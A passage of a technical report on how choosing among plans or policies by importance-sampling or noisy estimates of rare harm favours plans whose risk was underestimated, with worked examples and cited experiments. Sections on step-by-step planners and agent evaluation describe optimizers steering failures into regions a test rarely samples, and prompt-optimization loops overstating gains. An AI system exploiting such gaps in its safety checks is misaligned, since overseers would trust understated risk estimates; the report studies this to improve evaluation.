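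A planner would more often look for the most useful plan whose estimated harm is under some limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) describes this as the natural approach when an agent has data from a safe policy and reweights it to estimate the risk of bolder ones. It warns that picking the boldest policy that still looks safe tends to select policies whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the five unsafe plans are also the most useful. The planner again picks an unsafe plan 83% of the time, however safe the other five are. If those five had zero harm, a planner looking for the lowest estimate would always pick one of them, but this planner would still pick an unsafe plan just as often.

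### Why a penalty on the standard error does not help

A common precaution is to choose the plan with the lowest value of

p̂ + λ · (standard error),

with λ set to 2, say, so that uncertain plans look worse. This works if the misleading estimates come with large error bars. Here they come with the smallest, because a run that misses a mode leaves that mode out of the variance as well.

In the ten-plan example, a run with h hits has a standard error of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ × √h from the second mode, which is zero if there are no hits. Let the correctly measured part of every estimate also carry a realistic sample relative error of 2%. The scores are then:

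| Plan | Estimate | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, mode missed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Safe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsafe, one hit | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ |

The penalty greatly raises the estimates for unsafe plans that the planner would have rejected anyway. It raises the estimates for the misread plan and the safe plan by the same percentage, so their order stays the same for every λ, and the planner still picks an unsafe plan about 83% of the time. Raising the misread plan's estimate to its true harm would require a λ of 450.

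A penalty can turn a right choice into a wrong one. Suppose an unsafe plan whose risk is underestimated has an estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%. A safe plan has an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, because its proposal covers every mode and some of the weights are uneven. Without a penalty, the safe plan is chosen. With λ = 2, the unsafe plan is chosen because its score is 2.18 × 10⁻⁶ and the safe plan's is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

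*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes an extreme form of this. Its method uses logs of past decisions to learn better decision rules for systems such as ad placement. It chooses the rule with the lowest reweighted loss plus λ times the standard error of that loss. A rule that never makes any of the logged decisions gets a weight of zero on every record, so its estimated loss and variance are both zero. If losses are zero or positive, no rule can score lower. The paper's remedy is to rescale losses to run from −1 to 0, so that anything the data do not cover counts as the worst outcome. Even then, a rule that avoids the logged decisions will be chosen if λ is too large.

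The same remedy for a harm probability would be to estimate the probability of *no* harm and subtract it from 1. This is safe but far too imprecise for rare harms. Detecting a harm probability of 10⁻⁵ would require estimating the probability of no harm to within about 10⁻⁶. If the contributions of harmless draws have a standard deviation of 1, that takes about 10¹² draws, while plain simulation measures the same harm probability to within 10% with 10⁷.

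Swaminathan and Joachims derive their penalty from a theorem with an additional term, which the penalty omits. This term is proportional to the largest allowed weight divided by the number of draws, and it does not shrink when the sample variance is zero. A term of this kind can be large enough to account for a missed mode. A run of n draws has about a 5% chance of missing a mode with hit probability 3/n, so with weights of 0.09 and 12,000 draws, a mode with a true probability as high as 3 × 0.09/12,000 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ could plausibly have been missed. This is more than the actual 9 × 10⁻⁶. But the calculation requires knowing the largest weight in advance, which can't be determined from the draws.

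### Low estimates with one plan and with many

These examples combine two errors. One is that a typical run gives a low estimate, which happens even with a single plan. The other comes from picking the lowest of several estimates. Changing the number of draws separates the two. The table uses the same unsafe plan, whose true harm is 10⁻⁵, and its last column refers to the mix of five unsafe and five safe plans.

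| Draws per plan | Median estimate, one plan | Average lowest estimate, ten unsafe plans | Chance of picking an unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 83% |
| 30,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 23% |
| 50,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3% |

At 1,000 draws, 90% of runs miss the second mode, so the typical estimate for one plan is already as low as it can get, and choosing the lowest of ten estimates cannot reduce it further. At 50,000 draws, a typical run estimates a single plan's probability exactly, but the lowest of ten estimates averages less than half the true probability. An analyst who tested the method on one plan at a time with 50,000 draws would therefore find nothing wrong.

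Retesting the chosen plan with fresh draws removes the bias from choosing the lowest estimate, but it doesn't reliably fix the error from missing the mode. With 12,000 draws, the new test misses it 30% of the time.

Requiring a plan's estimate to fall below a limit is also a form of selection, even if there is only one plan. With a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 12,000 draws, a single unsafe plan passes in 30% of runs, and whenever it passes, its estimate is ten times too low. Hu and Tang give the equivalent result for normally distributed noise. If a candidate's true value falls short of the pass mark by one standard deviation of the noise, its score is unbiased overall, but when it is accepted, its score is too good by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

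### Whether the errors average out over many decisions

Unbiased estimates are right on average, so if an organisation picks plans without looking at the estimates, the high and low errors cancel over thousands of decisions. Unsafe plans with at least one hit in their runs have an average estimate of 1.39 × 10⁻⁵, which balances the 30% of unsafe plans estimated at 10⁻⁶.

But the planner rejects plans with high estimates. Suppose it chooses among five unsafe and five safe plans a million times and carries out each chosen plan once. The estimates for the chosen plans add up to 1.2 expected cases of harm, while their true probabilities add up to 8.7. If plans were picked at random, both sums would be about 6. More decisions make the ratio of 8.7 to 1.2 more certain but don't bring it closer to 1.

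Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, make this point about the thousands of experiments that Netflix runs each year to decide which changes to launch. The bias of the winning option disappears as each experiment gets more data, but running more experiments doesn't remove it and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler took the features that Amazon tested in 2023 and that met the launch criteria, and compared the sum of their raw estimates with a sum corrected for selection. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller, although the correction relies on an assumed distribution of true effects.

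Even if overestimates and underestimates cancelled on average, their effects on the choice of plan would not. An unsafe plan loses to a safe plan whether its estimate is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³, so overestimating by a factor of 100 in some runs does not offset the underestimates in others.

### When choosing does little harm

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate is often reasonable. If the proposal distribution covers every plan's failures well and the relative error is around 10%, the bias is in the tens of percent, and mix-ups occur mainly between plans that are nearly equally safe, so they add little risk.

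The choice is also still right if the part of the harm that every run detects puts the plans in the correct order. If the safe plans in the example had a harm of 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶, no unsafe plan could have the lowest estimate, because the part that every run detects in an unsafe plan is 10⁻⁶.

Missing the same mode for every plan can also leave the ranking correct, but the estimates may then be too low for deciding whether to carry out any of the plans. Suppose all the plans depend on the same power supply, and its failure adds 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the harm of each. The proposal reaches power failures once in 100 million draws, so ten runs of 12,000 draws almost certainly contain none. Two plans with estimated harms of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ then have true harms of 10 × 10⁻⁶ and 11 × 10⁻⁶. The planner correctly chooses the first, but its estimate is ten times too low, and a limit of 5 ×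 10⁻⁶ would wrongly accept both.

Hu and Tang's model treats this as a shared error, which shifts all the candidates' estimates together and so doesn't affect which one is lowest. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of sharing errors with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50%, and the winning estimate is right on average.

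The ranking is preserved only if the miss is common to all plans. If the proposal sampled a power failure once in 10,000 draws, some plans' runs would contain one and others would not. The ranking would again depend on chance, unless all the plans were scored on the same draws.

### What a stronger search finds

If every plan's hidden mode were equally easy to hit, the number of draws needed per plan would grow slowly with the number of plans. If each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the mode, keeping the chance of completely missing at least one plan's mode at 5% takes about 53,000 draws per plan for ten plans, 99,000 for a thousand and 168,000 for a million.

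In practice, a proposal covers some plans much better than others. According to *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020), most importance sampling methods build the proposal for one fixed decision, so they don't carry over directly when an optimizer keeps changing the decision. Some proposals work for every allowed decision, but as *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) notes of one such method, they rely on special structure, such as uncertain quantities that are independent and take only two values. Fitting a new proposal to each plan leads to a circular problem described in *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025), because finding a good decision requires a good proposal, which itself depends on having a good decision.

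With a fixed proposal, an optimizer can favour plans whose failures are rarely sampled, even when all the plans are equally dangerous. Suppose the situation consists of two independent standard normal quantities, and each plan fails when the situation lies more than 4.75 standard deviations out in that plan's own direction. Every plan then has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The analyst centres the proposal on the first plan's most probable failure point and takes 10,000 draws. The typical estimate is about right for that plan. By the rough forecast used earlier for lognormal weights, it falls to about 80% of the truth for a plan whose direction differs by 30 degrees, about 40% at 45 degrees and a few percent at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, a run almost never contains a failure, so the estimate is almost always zero.

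A planner that adjusts its plan step by step to lower the estimate will therefore turn the plan's failures away from the proposal. This requires neither information about the proposal nor an intent to deceive. The estimate falls when a plan gets safer or when its failures move to where the proposal rarely samples, and in this family only the second is possible.

A search can usually find both plans that are safer and plans that only look safer because their harm is underestimated. Suppose a planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimated probability of harm, and 10% of candidate plans are safe, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and an accurate estimate. The rest have a probability of 10⁻⁵, of which 9 × 10⁻⁶ lies in a second mode. For most of these, 1% of the proposal's draws land in that mode, so the estimate is close to the truth. For one candidate in a hundred, only one draw in 100,000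 lands there on average, and a run of 12,000 draws misses the mode 89% of the time.

| Candidates examined | Chance that the chosen plan has a missed mode | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its average true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 9% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 20% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 59% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

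Searching up to about 25 candidates makes the chosen plan safer, because the planner mostly finds safe plans. Beyond that, it increasingly finds the rare plans that the proposal covers badly, and the true harm rises again while the estimate keeps falling. With a thousand candidates, the chosen plan is more dangerous than one picked at random. The proportions are invented, and with fewer badly covered plans the harm would start rising at a larger number of candidates. But as long as such plans exist and their estimates can fall below those of the safe plans, a large enough search will find them. With ten times as many draws per plan, the planner would still have a 95% chance of choosing a badly covered plan from a thousand candidates.

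Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, construct an abstract example in which an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from records of past actions and their rewards. In half the situations, one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. In the other half, every action is bad, earning −1 or −5. The best possible policy averages 0. With few records, however, an optimizer can choose an untried action in each situation where the recorded action turned out badly. All those records then get a weight of zero, only the record with a reward of 1 remains, and the estimated value of the policy is 1, even though the policy may well be picking the −5 actions in the bad situations. They stress that this does not contradict unbiasedness, which holds for any policy fixed in advance, because the optimizer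 chooses its policy to exploit the gaps in one particular sample.

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate can also exploit errors in the simulator or world model, and drawing more samples does not correct those errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a predictive model can be accurate and stable on past data and still predict arbitrarily large gains that do not exist, because its small systematic errors grow in the situations that the optimized policy brings about. In their examples, this happens even when half of the data is used to choose the policy and the other half to train a separate model that evaluates it. Splitting the data removes errors that differ by chance between the halves, but both models can have the same systematic error.

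## Experiments on choosing by importance-weighted or noisy estimates

Most experiments on choosing by reweighted estimates come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have logs of how one policy behaved and want to know how another would have done. The logs are draws from the proposal distribution, and each candidate policy defines its own true distribution. A logged sequence of actions is called a *trajectory*, and its weight is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced the logs. The weight is a product over all the steps, so long trajectories tend to have extreme weights.

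### Picking the worse of two policies

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show that choosing between two policies by their importance sampling estimates can pick the worse one more than half the time, even though both estimates are unbiased. They call a selection method *fair* if, whenever it makes a choice, it is at least as likely to pick the best option as any other.

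Doroudi and colleagues give their simplest example in an abridged 2018 version of their paper. The policy that produced the logs takes an action with reward 0.1 nine times in ten, and otherwise an action with reward 1. The other policy always takes the second action. They find that choosing by importance sampling from a single logged action selects the first policy 90% of the time, although its average reward is 0.19 and the other's is 1.

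If we read the rewards as harms, the estimates stay the same, but the planner now picks the plan with the lower estimate. Plan A produced the logs, and plan B always takes the more harmful action.

| Logged action | Chance | Estimated harm of A | Estimated harm of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (harm 0.1) | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Severe (harm 1) | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| True average | | 0.19 | 1 |

Nine times in ten, the planner estimates that B is harmless and chooses it, although B does about five times as much harm as A. If the planner instead simulated each plan once, B would never look safer than A, because B's simulated harm would always be 1.

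When the estimates are of reward, the error favours familiar plans, because a policy unlike the logged one looks worthless. When they are of harm, the same policy looks safe, so the error favours the unfamiliar plan.

More draws help only if the severe action is common enough in the logs. If it has probability q per draw, B looks harmless after n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is above one half when q is below about 0.69/n. Lowering q also makes A safer, so the wrong choice becomes more likely and worse. In a variant with 50 successive choices between two actions, only one sequence has any value. If the logged actions are chosen at random, Doroudi and colleagues calculate that importance sampling would need more than 10¹⁴ trajectories to be fair.

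### Late and long-lasting effects

In a larger example, an agent moves along a chain of ten states. Going left returns it to the start and earns 1. Going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each further move right earns 10. Each logged trajectory contains 200 random moves. A short-sighted policy goes left 99% of the time, and a far-sighted one goes right 99% of the time. Their true values, calculated directly, are about 198 and 1,730.

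With 1,000 logged trajectories, ordinary importance sampling gave the short-sighted policy the higher estimate around 60% of the time. *Weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws, did so around 95% of the time.

The weights explain both results. A random trajectory matches either policy in only about half its steps, and its typical weight is around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. In nearly every run, both ordinary estimates are below 10⁻⁸⁰, so their order depends mostly on which policy happened to get the closer match. Dividing by the sum of the weights returns the estimates to a normal size, but they then reflect little more than the reward of the best-matching trajectory. Even the best match for the far-sighted policy moves right in only about 60% of its steps, so it spends little time at the end of the chain.

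If the rewards were harms, weighted importance sampling would choose the plan with almost nine times as much harm 95% of the time. That plan causes harm only after a long run of particular actions, which the logs rarely contain in full. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a person glancing at the data would see the pattern, because the logs show what happens at the end of the chain. Importance sampling cannot use this information, because it weights each trajectory as a whole, with no assumptions about how the steps fit together.

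Importance sampling also favours policies that do well in short trajectories. In another example, half the trajectories have 2 steps and half have 80. Policy X earns rewards mainly in the short ones and policy Y mainly in the long ones. The true values are about 1.4 for X and 39.6 for Y, but the median estimates were 0.98 for X and 0.010 for Y. The estimate for Y is about 4,000 times too low because it reflects only the short trajectories. Even when the long trajectories had only 20 steps, importance sampling preferred the worse policy more than half the time.

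Doroudi and colleagues reduce this problem by making a separate weighted estimate for each trajectory length and combining the estimates. In this example, the combined estimate always picked the better policy. In a second example, the policy affects how long a trajectory lasts. Their version of the estimate for that case still favoured the worse policy when the two policies were fairly close in value.

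Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested selection on a more realistic task, a simulator of patients with sepsis in which a policy chooses among eight combinations of treatments for up to 20 steps. They trained candidate policies with different settings, ranked them using 10,000 logged episodes of random treatment, and compared the ranking with the policies' true values. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict future rewards from each situation and action, gave the most reliable ranking but took much more computation than weighted importance sampling. A fixed policy would agree with random treatment for all 20 steps only about once in 10¹⁸ episodes, so weighting whole episodes has almost no matching data to use here. Tang and Wiens suggest using a method that needs less computation, such as weighted importance sampling, to shortlist candidates,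 then fitted Q evaluation to choose among them.

### Conditions for a fair choice

Doroudi and colleagues prove that importance sampling chooses fairly between two policies if

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ |difference in true value| · √(2n / ln 2),

where w is the largest possible weight for each policy, V is the largest possible total reward, and no reward is negative. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean. The condition holds when both policies stay close to the one that produced the logs, or when they differ greatly in value. In the 200-step example, the largest weight is 1.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁵⁹, so no realistic number of trajectories would satisfy it.

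For a harm that either happens or does not, V is 1. In the earlier example of screening safe and unsafe plans, an unsafe plan has a 10⁻⁵ chance of harm, a safe one has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance, and the largest weight is 0.09. Even if we ignore the safe plan's weights, the condition requires about 44 million draws. But about 7,000 draws are enough to make the right choice more likely than not, so the guarantee is very loose, as Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge.

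Their algorithm makes no choice when the condition fails. It needs a guess at the difference in true value that does not exceed the real difference. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) A second algorithm avoids the guess by choosing only when the two estimates differ by more than a margin based on the largest weights. With 12,000 draws and a 5% limit on wrong choices, the margin in the same example is about 0.001, a hundred times the unsafe plan's true harm, so the algorithm would almost never choose.

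They also consider defining the better policy as the one more likely to win a trial of a given size. This may suit a company planning an experiment, but it is a poor standard for rare harms. If one plan causes 1 unit of harm in one run out of a hundred and another causes 0.001 units in every run, the first plan wins 99% of single trials, although its average harm is ten times higher.

### Whether the typical error can be on the high side

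Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found that reweighting modestly underestimates a classifier's risk in many data sets and greatly overestimates it in a few. Their histograms, discussion and conclusion all show this pattern, but their abstract states the reverse.

This happens because Kouw and Loog's data come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is narrower than the true distribution, a standard normal. Points far from the centre are therefore too rare in the data and get large weights. By direct calculation, about 75% of individual weights are below their average of 1. Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 data sets of each size and computed the reweighted squared error of a fixed classifier on each. With two points per data set, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as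 above it. The imbalance had nearly disappeared by 32 points.

They then used the estimates to choose a parameter, λ, which they added to the classifier's slope. With two points, the data sets that gave low estimates of the risk led to values of λ that were too high by about 1 on average. So most data sets overestimate λ, not the risk.

Kouw and Loog expect the sign to reverse when the data come from a wider distribution than the true one. Common points near the centre then have the largest weights, and unusual draws have small ones. For data with a standard deviation of 1.41, about 60% of weights are above average, but none is more than 1.41 times the average. But once the data's standard deviation exceeds about twice the true one, most weights are below average again.

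So it is not a general rule that most runs of importance sampling underestimate. But by the earlier limit from Markov's inequality, the median estimate is at most twice the true probability, while it can be a thousand times too low, or zero. If a typical run is badly wrong about a small probability, its estimate is therefore too low.

### Learning from one shared batch

So far each choice has been between a few fixed policies. A learning algorithm searches a large family of policies and scores them all on the same logs, so it can adapt its choice to the gaps in those logs. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call the resulting error *propensity overfitting*. A propensity is the logged policy's probability of taking an action, and the importance weights divide by it.

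They illustrate it with k possible inputs and k possible actions. The right action for an input has a loss of −2, every other action has a loss of −1, and the logged actions were chosen at random. If no input occurs twice in the logs, a rule that copies the logged action for every input gets a weight of k on each record, so its estimated loss is −k or lower. With k = 1,000, this rule appears at least 500 times better than the best possible rule, although the random actions it copies are nearly always wrong.

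Adding 2 to every loss should not change which rule is best, but it reverses the error. The losses are now 0 and 1, so a rule that avoids every logged action gets an estimated loss of zero, which is the problem described in the previous section. The same problem arises when estimating the probability of harm, because harms are never negative. An algorithm that minimises reweighted harm can lower its estimate by moving probability to actions with no draws.

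Swaminathan and Joachims tested this on four standard data sets in which each item has several yes-or-no labels. They trained a simple model on 5% of the data and used it to generate logs. The learners saw only the number of wrong labels in each logged guess. One learner minimised the ordinary unbiased estimate plus a penalty for its standard error, and the other used a self-normalised estimate (weighted importance sampling). Both capped very large weights. The table gives averages over ten runs for two of the data sets, TMC (22 labels) and LYRL (4 labels).

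| Estimate and sign of the losses | TMC, average weight | TMC, wrong labels per test item | LYRL, average weight | LYRL, wrong labels per test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, positive | 0.000 | 17.3 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| Unbiased, negative | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Self-normalised, positive | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Self-normalised, negative | 0.94 | 2.07 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

For any rule fixed in advance, the expected average weight is 1. With positive losses on TMC, the average weight was zero to three decimals, so the learned rule gave almost no probability to the logged actions. It got about 17 of 22 labels wrong, which is worse than random guessing, while the model that produced the logs got 3.4 wrong. The penalty on the standard error did not prevent this, because it also goes to zero when the weights do.

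Self-normalising largely fixed the problem here. It keeps the estimate within the range of the observed losses, so adding a constant to every loss no longer affects the choice. The penalty still helped, since the self-normalised learner made 3.6 errors on TMC without it and 2.1 with it. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool for evaluating policies from logs, although, judging by its title, it favours additive corrections.

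Neither self-normalisation nor the average weight protects against a missed mode of tiny probability. If a run misses a mode with a true probability of 10⁻⁵, the expected total weight of the other draws falls from 1 to 0.99999. If those draws are all harmless, the estimated harm is zero, and dividing by the sum of their weights leaves it at zero. These experiments show that optimizers exploit gaps in shared data, but the gaps were easy to detect because they covered most of what the learned rule did.

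### Language models that keep their best-scoring instructions

Choosing by noisy scores causes problems even without reweighting. In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured this in a study of language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test items, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Every round uses the same items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items not used for selection.

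The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and design before the first run, and used eight random seeds for each of four combinations of model and task. The final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In a task of sorting banking questions, the reported gain for loops with 16 selection items was 12.5 points, but true accuracy ended 0.6 points lower than it started, a change within the noise.

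For first-round changes chosen with 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 predicted by the bell-curve model of selection. The predictions were much less accurate for individual combinations of AI model and task. The bell-curve model also does not describe later rounds, in which the current instruction has already benefited from luck on the same items.

A misleading score did not always lead to a worse choice. On a question-sorting task, using 256 items instead of 16 raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on school mathematics the true gain did not clearly rise. For GEPA, a published program that optimizes instructions, the true gain was about the same with few or many items. With 16 items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task, but the true gain was 19.2. When GEPA started from an already good program, it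 reported gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve complete runs. One rule chose a candidate on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, its runs ended 1.6 points below those of the simple rule, with a standard error of 1.2. Hu and Tang suggest that the current version's lucky score may already make it harder for new candidates to be accepted. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

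These results concern accuracy on ordinary questions, and Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming tasks. Their scores are plain averages of outcomes that occur often, so a few hundred items are enough to reveal the error. If a harm had a probability of 10⁻⁵, 256 tests would almost always show no harm, and every candidate would get the same perfect score.

### Accurate models that predict gains where none exist

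A planner might avoid noisy weights by training a model to predict what each action would do. But as the previous section noted, Bastani and colleagues proved in February 2026 that even accurate and stable models can predict gains that do not exist. In their simplest example, a treatment's dose ranges from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises in a straight line up to a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only about 6% of the maximum benefit. But its highest prediction is at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is zero. Retraining on a second sample gives the same line, so it would not reveal the error.

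They also built a simulation of matching refugees to cities, using published figures from the United States. Employment depended on the refugee and on the city, but not on the combination, so no matching could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used the models to choose the matching with the highest predicted employment for 1,000 others and to estimate how much it would help. The method from an influential earlier study gave estimated gains of around 60%. Retraining on resampled data reduced the false gains for some kinds of model but not for others.

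Importance weighting was correct on average in the same simulation, but too noisy to be useful. It can count only refugees whose recorded city matches the proposed one. With 43 equally common cities, that would be about 23 people out of 1,000. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, when there is enough to train a convincing model but not enough for a precise weighted check. They found that 53 of 55 relevant papers in the journal *Management Science* had relied on a model to evaluate their own recommendations.

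The simulation shows that using a predictive model instead of the weights can replace noise with a stable error, which an optimizer can exploit just as well. It does not test rare harms or show that real refugee matching fails. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the original researchers developed estimates that do not rely on such a model to support the gains reported in the earlier study.

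### A direct test on AI plans or agents

A direct test would estimate the probability of a rare harm for many AI plans or agents, choose the one with the lowest estimate, and then measure its true harm. A search found no such experiment. The closest work is *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which estimates how often trained agents fail at simulated driving and at controlling a simulated humanoid. It warns that plain simulation can miss failures entirely and so lead people to deploy unsafe agents. It instead concentrates tests on situations likely to cause failure, while keeping the estimates unbiased. This method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

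The method chooses which situations to test based on where related agents that fail more often have failed. This is efficient if strong agents fail in the same situations as weak ones. If a strong agent also fails in a way that the weaker ones never did, the tests may seldom trigger that failure, making it a missed mode. Choosing the agent with the lowest estimated failure probability would then favour agents with unusual failures.

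The experiments in this section support the mechanism behind that concern, but they don't show how often it would mislead someone choosing among real AI plans. That depends on how many candidates have a failure mode that the proposal distribution covers badly, and none of the studies measured this for rare harms. A direct test is feasible if each simulation takes little compute. Measuring a harm probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% takes about 10 million plain draws, so the ten billion that Bai and colleagues ran on their digit classifier would be enough to check a thousand chosen plans.

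## Upper bounds and fresh tests, and what they cost

Most common safeguards against a misleadingly low estimate correct the bias from choosing among plans, but not the error from a mode the sampler missed. Some make the estimate even lower.

### Testing the chosen plan on new draws

A *fresh test* re-estimates the chosen plan's harm from draws that weren't used to choose it. This removes the bias introduced by choosing the plan, but a fresh run of 12,000 draws still misses the unsafe plan's second mode 30% of the time. When it does, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

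Suppose the planner chooses among five unsafe and five safe plans, as before, and accepts the chosen plan only if its fresh estimate is below 5 × 10⁻⁶. It picks an unsafe plan 83% of the time, and 30% of those plans pass the test. So 25% of searches end with an unsafe plan, 17% with a safe plan and 58% with a rejection. Of the plans that pass, 60% are unsafe.

If the planner tests the next plan on its list after each rejection, the test becomes another round of selection. With ten unsafe plans, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. A large search also tends to find plans that the proposal covers badly, and a fresh test with the same proposal will usually miss the same modes. The test is more useful if it draws from a different proposal or from the true distribution.

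*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes ELF, a learning algorithm with a built-in fresh test. ELF trains classifiers whose predictions affect people later. For example, a bank's loan decisions can affect applicants' savings two years afterwards. ELF splits past records into two parts and uses one to choose a candidate classifier. On the other part, it reweights the recorded outcomes by importance sampling and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness. If the bound is too high, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

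Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with simulated later effects. In 500 trials, it never returned an unfair classifier. With fewer than 1,000 records it returned no classifier, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, while methods without ELF's fairness guarantee exceeded 90%.

ELF offers two confidence bounds, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the one used. The first uses Student's t distribution and is exact only if the average of the reweighted outcomes is normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable for thousands of records with outcomes of ordinary size, but not for a rare harm. If a run misses the unsafe plan's second mode, the t bound is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ and the plan passes. The second bound uses Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin at 12,000 draws, about 0.001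 as calculated earlier, is so wide that every plan fails. With this bound, passing a safe plan with a harm of 2 × 10⁻⁶ under a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.3 billion draws.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer records for making the choice, because some are kept for the test. Cross-validation uses each record for both purposes in turn, but Iyengar and colleagues point out that with a few large batches it evaluates decisions made from less than the full data, so its estimates are too pessimistic. Leaving out one record at a time avoids this but requires solving a new optimization problem for every record. A planner with a simulator can draw new situations for the test instead.

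### Why unlimited weights allow no upper bound

A confidence bound has to allow for failures that the run did not sample. If the weights have no upper limit, no useful bound can do this.

Suppose some rule turns the contributions of n draws into a 95% upper bound U on their mean. If we alter the problem so that each draw has a tiny probability τ of contributing v/τ instead of its usual amount, the mean becomes at least v. But with probability at least 1 − nτ, a run contains none of these huge contributions, and U is the same as in the original problem. The rule has to work for the altered problem too, so U must be at least v in at least 95% of the altered problem's runs. In the original problem, U must therefore be at least v in at least 95% − nτ of runs. Since we can make v as large and τ as small as we like, U has to be infinite in at least 95% of runs.

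The result goes back to Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it for quantities with no limit in either direction, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) derives the version for non-negative quantities. A harm probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 is always valid, but the same argument rules out a much tighter bound.

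Markov's inequality still gives a lower bound. An estimate is at least 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs, so the true probability is above a twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. Importance sampling with unlimited weights can therefore give evidence that a plan is dangerous, but cannot certify that it is safe. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), the standard one-sided bounds all require more than non-negativity, such as a known range, a known limit on the variance or a condition on the tail.

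Estimating the missing information from the same run does not work. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* gives a bound for losses with no upper limit that requires the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, and suggests estimating this ratio from the sample if unknown. The bound held up well in the paper's simulations with smooth heavy-tailed losses. For a run of 12,000 draws that misses the unsafe plan's second mode, however, the estimated ratio gives a bound of about 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, even though the formula gives no finite bound with the true ratio.

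An analyst who can compute the weight at any point can also count every situation whose weight exceeds some cap as a failure. The upper bound is then the true probability of those situations plus a bound on the probability of the remaining failures. In the earlier two-sided example, with a proposal centred at 4 and 10,000 draws, the best cap gives a bound of about 0.8, because the proposal seldom samples the region that holds most of the true distribution. A much lower bound requires knowing where failures cannot occur, as in the method that encloses the failure set from outside.

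### Capping the weights with ordinary draws

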